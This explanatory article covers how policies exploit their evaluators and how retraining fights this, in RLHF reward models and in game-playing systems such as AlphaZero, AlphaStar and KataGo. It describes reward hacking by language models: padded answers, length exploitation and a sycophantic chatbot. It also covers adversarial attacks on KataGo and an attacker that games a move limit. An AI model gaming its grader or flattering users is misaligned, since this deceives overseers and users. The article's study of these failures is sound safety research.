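# Continually Retrained and Frozen Evaluators as a Defence Against Exploitation

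## What an evaluator is and how training against it exposes its errors

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a grader scores the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. Depending on the task, it chooses moves in a board game, actions in a video game or the words of an answer.

Some tasks can be graded directly. A finished game of Go has a winner, and a short program can check a sum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes checkable rewards like these as the current standard for language models, though open-ended work such as counselling and creative writing rarely allows them. For such work, and for tasks where the result arrives too late to guide each step, developers train another model, called an evaluator, to supply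 the grade. In games, the evaluator can be a value network, which estimates the expected final result from a given position. A reward model is an evaluator that scores a piece of behaviour, often a chatbot's answer, and its score should track how highly a person would rate that behaviour.

The two kinds of evaluator learn from different data. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, value functions learn by regression on the returns that the policy goes on to collect, while reward models usually learn from judgments comparing answers to the same prompt.

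Any evaluator makes mistakes, and training rewards the policy as much for the evaluator's mistakes in its favour as for real quality. An exploit is bad behaviour that the evaluator scores highly. Developers can keep the evaluator fixed while the policy trains, or retrain it on the policy's current behaviour.

### Turning comparisons into scores

People compare two things more consistently than they assign absolute marks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, relied on this when they scaled learning from human comparisons up to modern neural networks. Their reward model, like most since, follows a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

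$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 1. The gap is 0.5, so the predicted probability is 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 0.62, which means raters should pick A in about 62 of 100 comparisons. Only the gap matters, as in chess ratings, so scores of 101.5 and 101 would give the same prediction.

Developers fit the model to pairs of answers that people have already compared. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. For the pair above, the loss is 0.47 if the rater chose A and 0.97 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the network to lower the total loss, which pulls the predicted frequencies towards the observed ones. For kinds of answer that never appeared in a comparison, the network extrapolates a score that this procedure does not check.

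### Distribution shift

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a language model to imitate example answers. They sample pairs of answers from that model, ask people to compare them, and fit a reward model to the choices. They then use the reward model as the evaluator, training the language model, now called the policy, on its scores. From the first update, the policy moves away from the model whose answers the raters saw, so the evaluator has to grade outputs from a different distribution than the one it was trained on. This is called distribution shift.

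More data of the original kind may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that, even with unlimited comparisons, a reward model fitted as well as possible to the starting policy's answers generally does worse on the later policy's answers than a model fitted to those later answers. The result assumes that the reward model is too limited to reproduce human preferences everywhere. Fitting such a model favours accuracy on the kinds of answers that were labelled.

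Developers measure how far the policy has moved with the KL divergence. For a policy π and its starting point π_ref,

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The value is zero when the two give every answer the same probability. A policy that always gives an answer its starting point gave one time in a thousand has moved by log 1000, about 6.9 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Most RLHF training subtracts this quantity, times a weight β, from the reward. The penalty keeps the policy near the answers that the reward model learned from, but it measures only distance, so it charges the same for a move towards excellent answers as for an equally large move towards exploits.

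If the policy moves far enough, training reaches overoptimisation, where the evaluator's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data but fails on new data. An overoptimised policy first improves in true quality, then loses that gain because the score was the wrong target.

### Three training regimes

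A frozen evaluator keeps the same parameters throughout policy training:

1. Sample answers from the starting policy and ask people to compare them.
2. Fit the evaluator to the comparisons and fix its parameters.
3. Train the policy against it, usually with a KL penalty, and stop.

Iterated retraining alternates between the two models:

1. Sample answers from the latest policy and collect fresh comparisons.
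2. Refit the evaluator, normally on old and new comparisons together.
3. Train the policy against the new evaluator, then return to step 1.

Online retraining removes the pauses. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, three processes run side by side and feed one another:

1. The policy acts and updates itself to raise its predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of short clips from that behaviour and sends them to a person.
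3. The reward model refits to all the comparisons so far and passes its new parameters to the policy.

Under iterated and online retraining, but not under the frozen regime, the policy generates the evaluator's next training data. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) therefore models the policy and the evaluator as players in a game.

### A toy example with padded answers

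Suppose a policy can write three kinds of answer. Ordinary answers have true worth 1, and the evaluator scores them at 1. Better answers have true worth 2 and score 1.5, so the evaluator underrates them but still ranks them above ordinary answers. Padded answers are long and repetitive and have true worth 0. They score 3 because no rater labelled one and the network extrapolated badly. Before training, 89.9% of the answers are ordinary, 10% are better and 0.1% are padded.

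Lambert derives the policy that does best against a fixed score under a KL penalty. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and harder optimisation. Applied to the toy policy, the formula gives these figures:

| Penalty weight β | Better answers | Padded answers | Mean score | Mean true worth | KL (nats) |
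|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 10% | 0.1% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.7% | 1.09 | 1.15 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 4.5% | 1.20 | 1.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 16% | 65% | 2.37 | 0.51 | 3.95 |
| 0.1 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | 3.00 | 0.00 | 6.91 |

Light optimisation helps because better answers start out a hundred times more common than padded ones and so gain more share. As β shrinks, the exponential factor outweighs that head start. At β = 0.25 it multiplies the weight of a better answer by about 400 and that of a padded answer by about 163,000. The mean score rises in every row of the table, so it doesn't show where true worth starts to fall. Researchers have since measured curves of this shape in controlled experiments.

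The developers run one round of correct labelling. They sample answers from the last policy in the table, nearly all of them padded, and ask raters to compare them with ordinary ones. The old evaluator predicted that raters would choose the ordinary answer 12% of the time, but they choose it 73% of the time, as a gap of 1 in true worth implies. Refitting lowers the evaluator's score for padded answers to 0. If the developers restart from the original policy and train at β = 0.1 again, 94% of the resulting policy's answers are better ones and mean true worth reaches 1.94. Training succeeds because the evaluator now ranks the kinds of answer correctly, even though it still underrates better answers by half a point.

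The outcome changes if the raters like padding too. Suppose they prefer a padded answer to a better one three times in four. The Bradley-Terry formula then scores padded answers at 2.6, which is log 3, or 1.1, above better ones. The same training produces padded answers 99.8% of the time. Retraining lowered the score for padded answers slightly without changing the behaviour, and another thousand labels from the same raters would only make the evaluator's estimate of their preference more certain. Lambert describes a similar real case, an OpenAI model that became sycophantic in 2025. Ordinary testers preferred it in side-by-side tests, and only expert testers reported that it "felt off".

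In one experiment, a policy exploited its evaluator by writing longer answers. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) trained a small evaluator on eight measurable features of an answer, including length, to distinguish demonstration answers from the policy's own. The evaluator then rewarded the policy for resembling the demonstrations. When the evaluator was frozen, the policy's mean answer length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens (word fragments), compared with 532 in the demonstrations. By the end, the evaluator rated the policy's answers as more demonstration-like than the demonstrations themselves. When the evaluator was refitted during training, mean length stayed near 648 tokens.

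Against the original model, the policy from the online run won 85.8% of comparisons and the policy from the frozen run won 58.1%. When the researchers removed length from the features, the win rates were 84.6% and 83.7%, so nearly all of the benefit of refitting came from stopping the policy from exploiting length. A single language model judged the comparisons, and the error margins leave out variation between training runs, but the gap between 85.8% and 58.1% is still hard to attribute to noise. Refitting needed no new human labels because the demonstrations were a fixed reference that the policy could not alter.

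### What retraining needs in order to work

One round of labels fixed the toy policy because four conditions held, each of which can fail separately: the policy visited the exploit, the raters labelled it correctly, the evaluator could learn and retain the correction, and the policy could still move away from the exploit.

Before training, a batch of 1,000 answers in the toy example contains no padded answers in 37% of draws. After hard optimisation, almost every answer is padded, so any batch shows the problem. Training against the flawed evaluator makes the exploit common enough to catch, which is the main reason to label the latest policy's output rather than more of the original output. However, the evaluator is then corrected only after the policy has learned the exploit. Baldo and colleagues, whose system uses a language model to spot exploits during training and write penalties for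 them, accept that it can only catch behaviour the policy already shows. Ackermann and colleagues avoid new labels by giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's answers. This can make better use of a few padded answers, but it can't correct the error if the data contain none.

What counts as a correct label depends on its source. The result of a game is the same whatever a value network predicts or a spectator thinks. Human preferences, however, drift during labelling and depend on how the question is framed, according to the slides for the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*.

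The evaluator can learn a correction only if its inputs reveal the difference and the new labels carry enough weight to matter without displacing the old ones. Wiliński and colleagues gave the initial data and a store of recent answers equal total weight at each refit. Even a lasting correction fixes only the errors that the labels covered. For example, if the toy policy could also write flattering answers, with true worth 0, a score of 2 and a starting share of 0.1%, removing the padding would leave it flattering the user 58% of the time at β = 0.1.

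Baldo and colleagues saw something similar in a counselling model. They added about 15,000 pairs targeting known exploits to about 30,000 original comparisons, refitted the reward model and trained a new policy on it. Scores on an outside benchmark rose and then fell as before, and the exploits were mostly different ones. Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reveal the problem, at 78.48% for the old reward model and 78.61% for the new. The experiment tested only one patch, though. The preferred answer in each new pair was one that triggered no penalty and that the old reward model already scored highly. The new pairs therefore added no new human judgement, and any other bias of the old model could pass into the new one.

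Moving away is an exploration problem, because a policy learns from the answers it samples. The last policy in the table writes a better answer about once in 33,000 attempts, so correcting the evaluator does little when there is almost never a better answer to reward. The toy example avoided this by restarting from the original policy, which requires a full training run. Christiano and colleagues fitted their Atari reward model before policy training began, to reduce the risk of the policy irreversibly learning bad behaviour from an unfitted one. In their robotics tasks they also adjusted a bonus for varied behaviour, since a changing reward can leave the policy exploring too little.

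### The case for freezing

Retraining changes the reward during training, so an update that raised the score earlier may lower it now. Christiano and colleagues chose their training algorithms partly for robustness to this. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward model, and its method is explicitly designed to keep the learning signal stable while the reward model tracks the policy. A frozen evaluator keeps the signal stable automatically, but it doesn't track the policy.

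A frozen evaluator also costs less in labour than one that is continually retrained. In the 2017 Atari experiments, 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human work, or roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Those raters watched clips one or two seconds long. Judging a long answer on medicine or law takes more time and better-paid raters, and continual retraining repeats that expense in every round.

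Freezing also makes audits repeatable. The same answer always gets the same score, so a higher average means the policy changed. Under online retraining, a change in either model can move the average, and the evaluator that shaped the policy early in training is lost by the end unless someone saves copies. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends documenting and versioning rubrics, thresholds and prompts together with the reward model for this reason. A fixed evaluator is also easier to inspect for faults. Wiliński and colleagues found the length shortcut by reading the frozen evaluator's coefficients, which were positive on length for both audiences they studied.

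A frozen evaluator can be safe to train against if the policy stays close to its starting point. In the toy table, stopping at β = 0.5 gives a true worth of 1.18, above the untrained 1.10 but well below the 1.94 available after a correct round of labels. Choosing that stopping point requires a measure of quality other than the evaluator's own score.

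## Self-play: how game results correct a value network

The final result of a board game is an independent measure of quality. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from their rules alone, retrains its value network on these results throughout training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. KataGo, an open-source Go program, uses the same method. Its developer, Wu (2019), reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that it needs about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable systems.

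### The training loop

AlphaZero has one neural network with two outputs. Given a board position s, it produces a probability for each legal move, written **p**, and a number v, which estimates the expected result for the player to move. The part that produces v is the value network. Training repeats five steps:

1. **Search.** From the current position, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one walks down a tree of possible moves, favouring moves with few visits so far, a high probability in **p** and a high average v in the positions beyond them. The share of visits that each move receives gives a new distribution over moves, **π**.
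2. **Play.** The program picks a move from **π**, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends.
3. **Score.** The rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program records z for every position in the game, from the point of view of the player to move.
4. **Update.** The program samples positions from recent games and adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower the loss.
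5. **Replace.** The updated network plays the next games.

The loss for one position is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls the move probabilities towards the moves the search preferred, and the third discourages large parameters.

The value network acts as the evaluator in step 1, because the search favours positions where v is high. The policy therefore moves toward positions that v overrates, as it moved toward padded answers in the toy example. The search has some protection because it averages v over many positions. Silver and colleagues argue that errors tend to cancel in the average, whereas the usual chess search carries the largest error up to the move it is choosing. But averaging would not remove an error shared by all the positions that follow a move. Simulations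 that reach the end of the game take their score from the rules instead of v.

KataGo predicts the probability of winning and is trained with the same kind of logarithmic loss that reward models use for comparisons. Both losses are lowest when the prediction equals the average result.

Step 4 needs a rule for what counts as recent. KataGo samples evenly from a moving window of the latest training positions, which grew from 250,000 to about 22 million over a 19-day run. By the end, the run had produced about 241 million positions from 4.2 million games, so the window held roughly the latest 9%. Older games drop out, which is useful early on because much weaker players played them.

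Programs also differ on step 5. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, adopted a new network only if it won 55% of its games against the current best. In KataGo, a new network must win 100 of 200 games. AlphaZero has no such test and updates one network continually.

Self-play produces far fewer game results than positions. On average, about 57 of KataGo's training positions share a single win or loss, and a loss doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged. KataGo plays most turns with a quick, shallow search to finish more games, and it learns to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board. In Wu's two-day test runs, training without the score and ownership predictions took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

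### A misjudged position

Suppose the value network scores a position at +0.8 for Black, which amounts to a 90% chance of winning. In fact Black wins only one game in five from there, an average result of −0.6. Treat the estimate as a single stored number. After each game that passes through the position, the program moves the number to reduce half the squared error, ½(z − v)², with a step size of 0.1:

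$$v \leftarrow v + 0.1\,(z - v)$$

A loss takes the value from 0.8 to 0.62 and a win takes it to 0.82. Losses come four times as often, so the expected value after one visit is 0.66. Each further visit closes a tenth of the remaining gap, which gives, after n visits,

$$E[v_n] = -0.6 + 1.4 \times 0.9^n$$

| Visits | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.80 |
| 1 | +0.66 |
| 5 | +0.23 |
| 8 | +0.003 |
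| 9 | −0.06 |
| 20 | −0.43 |
| 30 | −0.54 |

The expected value becomes negative at the ninth visit. Individual runs are noisier because each result is +1 or −1. In the long run, the value fluctuates around −0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.18.

Correction can stop before the estimate is accurate without doing harm. If Black has another move worth +0.1, the search starts to prefer that move once its estimate for the bad position falls below +0.1, which happens on average at the seventh visit. The estimate may then stay near +0.07, which is still much too high, but Black chooses correctly.

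If each position's value were stored separately, a position that never arose would stay at +0.8 however many games the program played. A real network uses the same parameters to evaluate different positions, so training on a game through one position also shifts its estimates of others. That may correct the value of a position the program has never met, or it may leave the error in place if the network treats the position as similar to ones that Black really does win.

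### What the result can and cannot correct

A game result is a grounded outcome signal, meaning that it doesn't depend on a judge's taste, unlike the raters' labels for padded answers. In Go, a program counts the finished board, and a player can change the count only through its moves. The policy may steer toward a position that the value network overrates, but the games from there still end in losses, and those losses become the training labels. The labels also need no human time. AlphaZero played 21 million training games of Go in 34 hours.

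Both sides in self-play are copies of the same program, so the result z still depends on how well that program plays. If neither copy can find the moves that punish Black, Black keeps winning and the results support the +0.8.

Ending self-play games early can also make their results less useful for correcting the evaluator. If a program resigns when its estimated winning chance is very low, the recorded loss depends partly on the evaluator's own estimate. KataGo plays every game to the end. Wu reports that this gives cleaner and less biased training targets and takes little extra computation, because the program searches less once one side is clearly losing.

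Game results provide accurate labels, one of the four conditions that a correction needs, but the policy must also visit the position. In self-play, both sides use the same network, so if it gives Black +0.8 in a position that White would win, it gives White −0.8. White's search therefore steers away from the position, which may hardly ever occur unless Black can force it. An outside opponent that does not use the network's estimates has no reason to avoid it.

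Underrated moves have a similar problem. AlphaZero adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search so that it tries unexpected moves. Wu noticed that the search could drop even a good move tried because of this noise if its first evaluation was negative. KataGo therefore gives every move the search has tried a minimum number of simulations, then removes most of the wasted ones from the training target.

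KataGo also creates unusual positions deliberately:

- In 5% of games, the program branches off near the opening, considers between 3 and 10 random moves, plays the best of them and adjusts the points given to White (the komi) to make the game fair. It then plays the game to the end.
- In 2.5% of positions, it tries an alternative move and searches for the reply. The training value for this branch is the search's own estimate of the winning chance, since no game result is available.

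Only the unusual openings add new game results. Wu included the variations mainly so that amateurs could use KataGo to analyse their games, and expected them to have little effect on its strength. The variations cover a tiny part of a game that allows almost any sequence of moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that self-play tends to find the easy exploits, but they still beat KataGo with an opponent that loses to amateurs.

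### Cycling

Self-play gives a program an opponent of matching skill at every stage, which is one reason programs learn so quickly from it. But the only opponent is the latest version, so a new network can beat its predecessor and still lose to an older network that its predecessor beat. Researchers call this forgetting, and it can repeat in a cycle.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which describes a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, explains cycling with rock-paper-scissors. A policy that prefers rock trains against itself and learns to play paper. Its successor learns scissors, and the one after that returns to rock. Each version beats the one before it without being better than the first. Neither AlphaGo Zero's test nor KataGo's would detect this cycling, because both compare a new network only with the one it would replace.

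The same process affects the value network. It trains on games between current players, so once both sides give up a strategy, the games produce no new positions from it and the old ones eventually leave the window. The network's estimates for those positions can then drift uncorrected. Cycling is also a standard concern outside board games. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes forgetting and overfitting to a single opponent as well-known problems of self-play.

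### Opponent pools and fictitious self-play

The usual remedy is to save frozen copies of the policy during training and keep playing against them. In fictitious self-play, the policy trains against an even mixture of all its past versions. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this mixture converges in theory to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

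Rock-paper-scissors shows why the pool slows the cycle. Suppose the pool contains one rock player and one paper player. Scissors beats paper and loses to rock, for an average of 0, while paper averages +0.5, so the best response is paper again. Scissors becomes the best response only when more than two-thirds of the pool plays paper. As the pool grows, the shares approach one third each, and no choice wins on average against that mixture.

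An even mixture wastes games on old versions that the policy always beats. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced prioritised fictitious self-play to address this. It chooses a past opponent B for policy A with probability

$$\frac{f(P[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(P[A \text{ beats } C])}$$

where the sum runs over all candidates C. With f(x) = (1 − x)², for instance, past players that A beats 100%, 90% and 50% of the time get weights of 0, 0.01 and 0.25. About 96% of the games then go to the opponent that wins half the time. This matters for exploits, because a rare but strong counter-strategy would be only one player among hundreds in an even mixture, and the policy could lose to it every time with little effect on its average.

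Vinyals and colleagues compared the methods in a simplified setting with one map and one of the game's three races. They measured forgetting by the policy's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. They measured strength by Elo rating, based on games against a separate set of test opponents.

| Opponents in training | Lowest win rate against past versions | Elo |
|---|---|---|
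| latest version only (self-play) | 46% | 1,519 |
| even mixture of past versions | 69% | 1,143 |
| prioritised past versions | 70% | 1,273 |
| half prioritised, half self-play | 71% | 1,540 |

Self-play produced a strong policy, but on average it lost more often than not to some earlier version of itself. Playing only past versions largely prevented this forgetting but made the policy much weaker for the same amount of training. Combining the two methods produced a strong policy that largely avoided forgetting. Its Elo was only 21 points higher than that of self-play alone, so only comparing Elo ratings would barely have revealed the forgetting.

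### AlphaStar's league

Past versions can only show a policy the strategies it has already used. AlphaStar's training therefore included opponents whose purpose was to find weaknesses. The full system, which the developers called a league, trained three kinds of policy:

- Main agents, one for each race, try to beat everyone. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against prioritised past players. The other 15% go to past exploiters and to old main agents that they can no longer beat.
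- Main exploiters play against the current main agents. When one beats all three in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league saves a frozen copy of it and resets the exploiter to its starting parameters.
- League exploiters play against all past players, looking for strategies that nobody in the league can beat. They have a 25% chance of being reset each time the league saves a copy.

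Resetting an exploiter stops it from becoming another good all-round player and makes it search for a new weakness. The saved copies stay in the pool, so a main agent still faces attacks on an old weakness after the exploiter that found it has moved on. Over 44 days the league created almost 900 players.

In the simplified setting, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The same additions raised the whole league's performance, measured with both sides choosing their best mixture of players, from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. In the full run, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles involving at least one exploiter among the saved players of one race, but about 200 among main agents alone. The main exploiters also became less successful over time, which suggests that the main agents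 had fewer exploitable weaknesses left.

AlphaStar's exploration relied heavily on human games. Every policy began by imitating them, and training penalised it for moving away from that imitation. Without human data, Elo in the simplified setting was 149. DeepMind attributes this to policies dropping strategies that are slow to improve, which then look worse because the policies no longer practise them.

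The final system ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's official server. It played anonymously, so its opponents could not study it over repeated games, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how exploitable it was.

Exploiters also need enough computing to keep up with the policies they attack. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a smaller-scale study of league training in StarCraft II, found that prioritised opponents let a policy consistently surpass its past versions. But with fewer training steps, its exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent, and the gap grew as training went on. Writing some of the flawed opponents by hand takes less computing. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), on poker, combines a league of the highest-rated past players with hand-designed players that bet too aggressively or too cautiously. It also keeps a separate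 store of earlier versions, including flawed ones, because they play in ways the hand-designed opponents don't cover.

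## KataGo: retraining after a known exploit

Unlike AlphaStar's league, which trained exploiters to attack its own main agents, KataGo's self-play included no such opponents. Wang and colleagues trained one separately, against a finished version of KataGo from June 2022. Their attacker won nearly every game with a trap that a novice can learn to avoid. In mid-December 2022, KataGo's developer, Wu, began retraining the program against the trap, and the researchers then attacked the retrained versions.

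### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group and removes it from the board. A group is permanently safe once it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both in one move. If two groups enclose each other and neither has two eyes, the one with fewer liberties is usually captured.

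The trap makes KataGo build a group that curves round and joins up with itself, which researchers call a cyclic group. It has three stages:

1. The attacker places a small group where KataGo can surround it. KataGo does so, and its surrounding stones link into a ring.
2. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside, while holding enough of the rest of the board for one big capture to decide the game.
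3. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it.

KataGo could escape by capturing the small inner group, which has few liberties of its own. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) estimates that an amateur would defend correctly virtually every time. KataGo fails because its value network misjudges the ring. For most of the game, the network typically gives KataGo more than a 99% chance of winning, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

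### Training an attacker against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues built their attacker much like KataGo, combining search with a small network that started from random parameters. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required being able to run the network on any position but not access to its parameters. An attacker that always loses learns slowly, so training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to later versions and deeper search as the attacker improved.

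The first run found a different exploit. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass while the scoring rules still favoured the attacker. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after only 20 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one day of computing on a V100 graphics chip). The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost every game against the patched program. They trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo, and after 2,223 GPU-days it had learned to capture rings. The second exploit took about a hundred times as much computing as the first, but only about a tenth of what Tseng and colleagues estimate for KataGo's own training.

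The cyclic attacker also beat KataGo without the passing rule. The table shows the attacker's win rate by the number of visits (search simulations) KataGo used per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. At ten million visits, it takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Deeper search clearly helps, but the last two rows have 50 games each, so the gap between them could be due to chance. Search cannot average out the error, because the network makes the same mistake in most of the positions the search examines.

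The attacker loses to amateurs, but its method also works for people. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won a game in which the bot started with nine extra stones. The attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it had never trained against either program and even the best human players almost never beat them.

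### Why self-play had not corrected it

Wu offered an explanation in the comments under the essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points of the board. Such a network can count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own. This gives the right answer when the group branches like a tree, because every branch ends. A ring has no end, so the network may count the same liberties two or three times.

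Suppose a ring has six liberties and the stones around it have nine. The ring loses the race, but if the network counts around the ring twice, it gets twelve liberties and predicts that the ring will win.

To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already included, which takes up more of its capacity. Wu guesses that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training would gain almost nothing by replacing the shortcut. Even when a ring appears in self-play, the other side may not try to capture it, and the result then reinforces the wrong estimate.

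Wu was over 70% confident in this account. His main evidence was that the misjudgment disappears when he edits a position to break the ring, even if the inner group stays surrounded. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a participant objected that the explanation was a guess because nobody had examined the network's internals to find a counting rule. Wang and colleagues did examine them, comparing the network's internal signals on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The signals differed mainly in a few channels of the 26th layer, and later retraining on cyclic positions changed those channels in a similar way. This shows where the network treats rings differently, but not that it counts liberties there.

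More self-play does not seem to fix the problem. Tseng and colleagues trained two new Go programs from scratch and tested them against cyclic attackers during training. The weakness appeared early and showed no sign of shrinking as the programs grew stronger.

### Starting games from cyclic positions

To repair the weakness, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games, from mid-December 2022, from hand-written positions in which an attacker was already carrying out the trap. KataGo then played both sides to the end and trained on the result. The labels still came from the rules of Go, and the new starting positions made sure that the policy visited the positions where labels were needed. Wu added more positions as online players found other kinds of ring, and the share of games that started this way grew to a few tenths of a percent.

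KataGo already used this method for other rare situations, such as the Flying Dagger, a complicated opening sequence. Wang, replying for his team in the forum thread *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, noted that targeted countermeasures had stopped players from reliably beating top programs with that opening. Wu reported that two months of training on cyclic positions had dramatically shifted the network's predictions, though some kinds of ring were harder to learn. In another thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, he called the repair a "very early experiment".

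By May 2023, after five months of retraining, KataGo lost none of 50 games to the original attacker at 32 visits. Even at one visit, the attacker won only 119 of 2,050 games, or about 6%. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against retrained versions of KataGo. It then won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings of stones, in a slightly different way.

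Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic attacker against KataGo's successive official releases from August to December 2023. It won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits. In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attacker to KataGo's training, and by May its win rate had fallen to 3%. The researchers then trained the older May 2023 attacker against the new network. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of its games.

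| KataGo network | Training on cyclic positions | Further training of the attacker (GPU-days) | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none | 2,223 (from scratch) | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

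### The gift attack

One attack on the December 2023 network did not use rings. Tseng and colleagues trained it from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to capture rings, so that training would explore other strategies. The resulting attacker took about 6% as much computing to train as KataGo and won 91% of games at 512 visits. The researchers called it the gift attack because KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

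Normally KataGo could immediately recapture one stone. But Go's superko rule forbids recreating an earlier board position, and the attacker arranges the stones so that the recapture would break this rule. One of the attacker's groups that was effectively dead then survives. The input to KataGo's network includes the moves that superko forbids, so the network had the information it needed.

Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions did not change when he switched to a different version of the superko rule. In the comments under *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' post about their work, he suggested that the network had probably learned that the shape was safe and missed the rare exception. The choice of superko rule almost never affects who wins, and the same arrangement of stones is harmless in ordinary games. The mistake takes only two or three moves to play out, so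 search finds it more easily than it finds a doomed ring, and the attack's win rate falls faster as visits increase. After Wu added positions from this attack in February 2024, the attacker won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

Training this attacker also exposed a flaw in how the researchers scored long games. They stopped games at 900 moves and scored the unfinished board. The attacker learned to prolong games to this limit with repeated captures, which could have earned it wins in positions that it would have lost if play had continued. Counting these games as losses cut the share that reached the limit from 59% to 22%. The share fell to zero only when the researchers penalised these games more than the heaviest possible defeat.

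### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Positions from known attacks made up well under 1% of KataGo's self-play, and most of the early ones came from people. Tseng and colleagues tested a more intensive version in which KataGo played whole games against an attacker. Starting from the June 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker, they ran nine rounds of two steps:

1. Retrain KataGo, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and 82% in self-play, until its win rate stops rising.
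2. Freeze the new KataGo and train the attacker against it, starting from the attacker's previous parameters.

In each round, KataGo soon learned to win over 95% of its games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training on, though it rarely reached 100%, even against an opponent that plays poor Go. It also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds. The training window was large enough to hold games from every round, so old attacks stayed in the data, whereas old strategies can drop out in ordinary self-play.

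The ninth version of KataGo still lost to attackers it had not trained against. The attacker from the ninth round won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, using 26% as much compute in total as its opponent. The researchers also trained two attackers without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, using about 5% and 9% as much compute.

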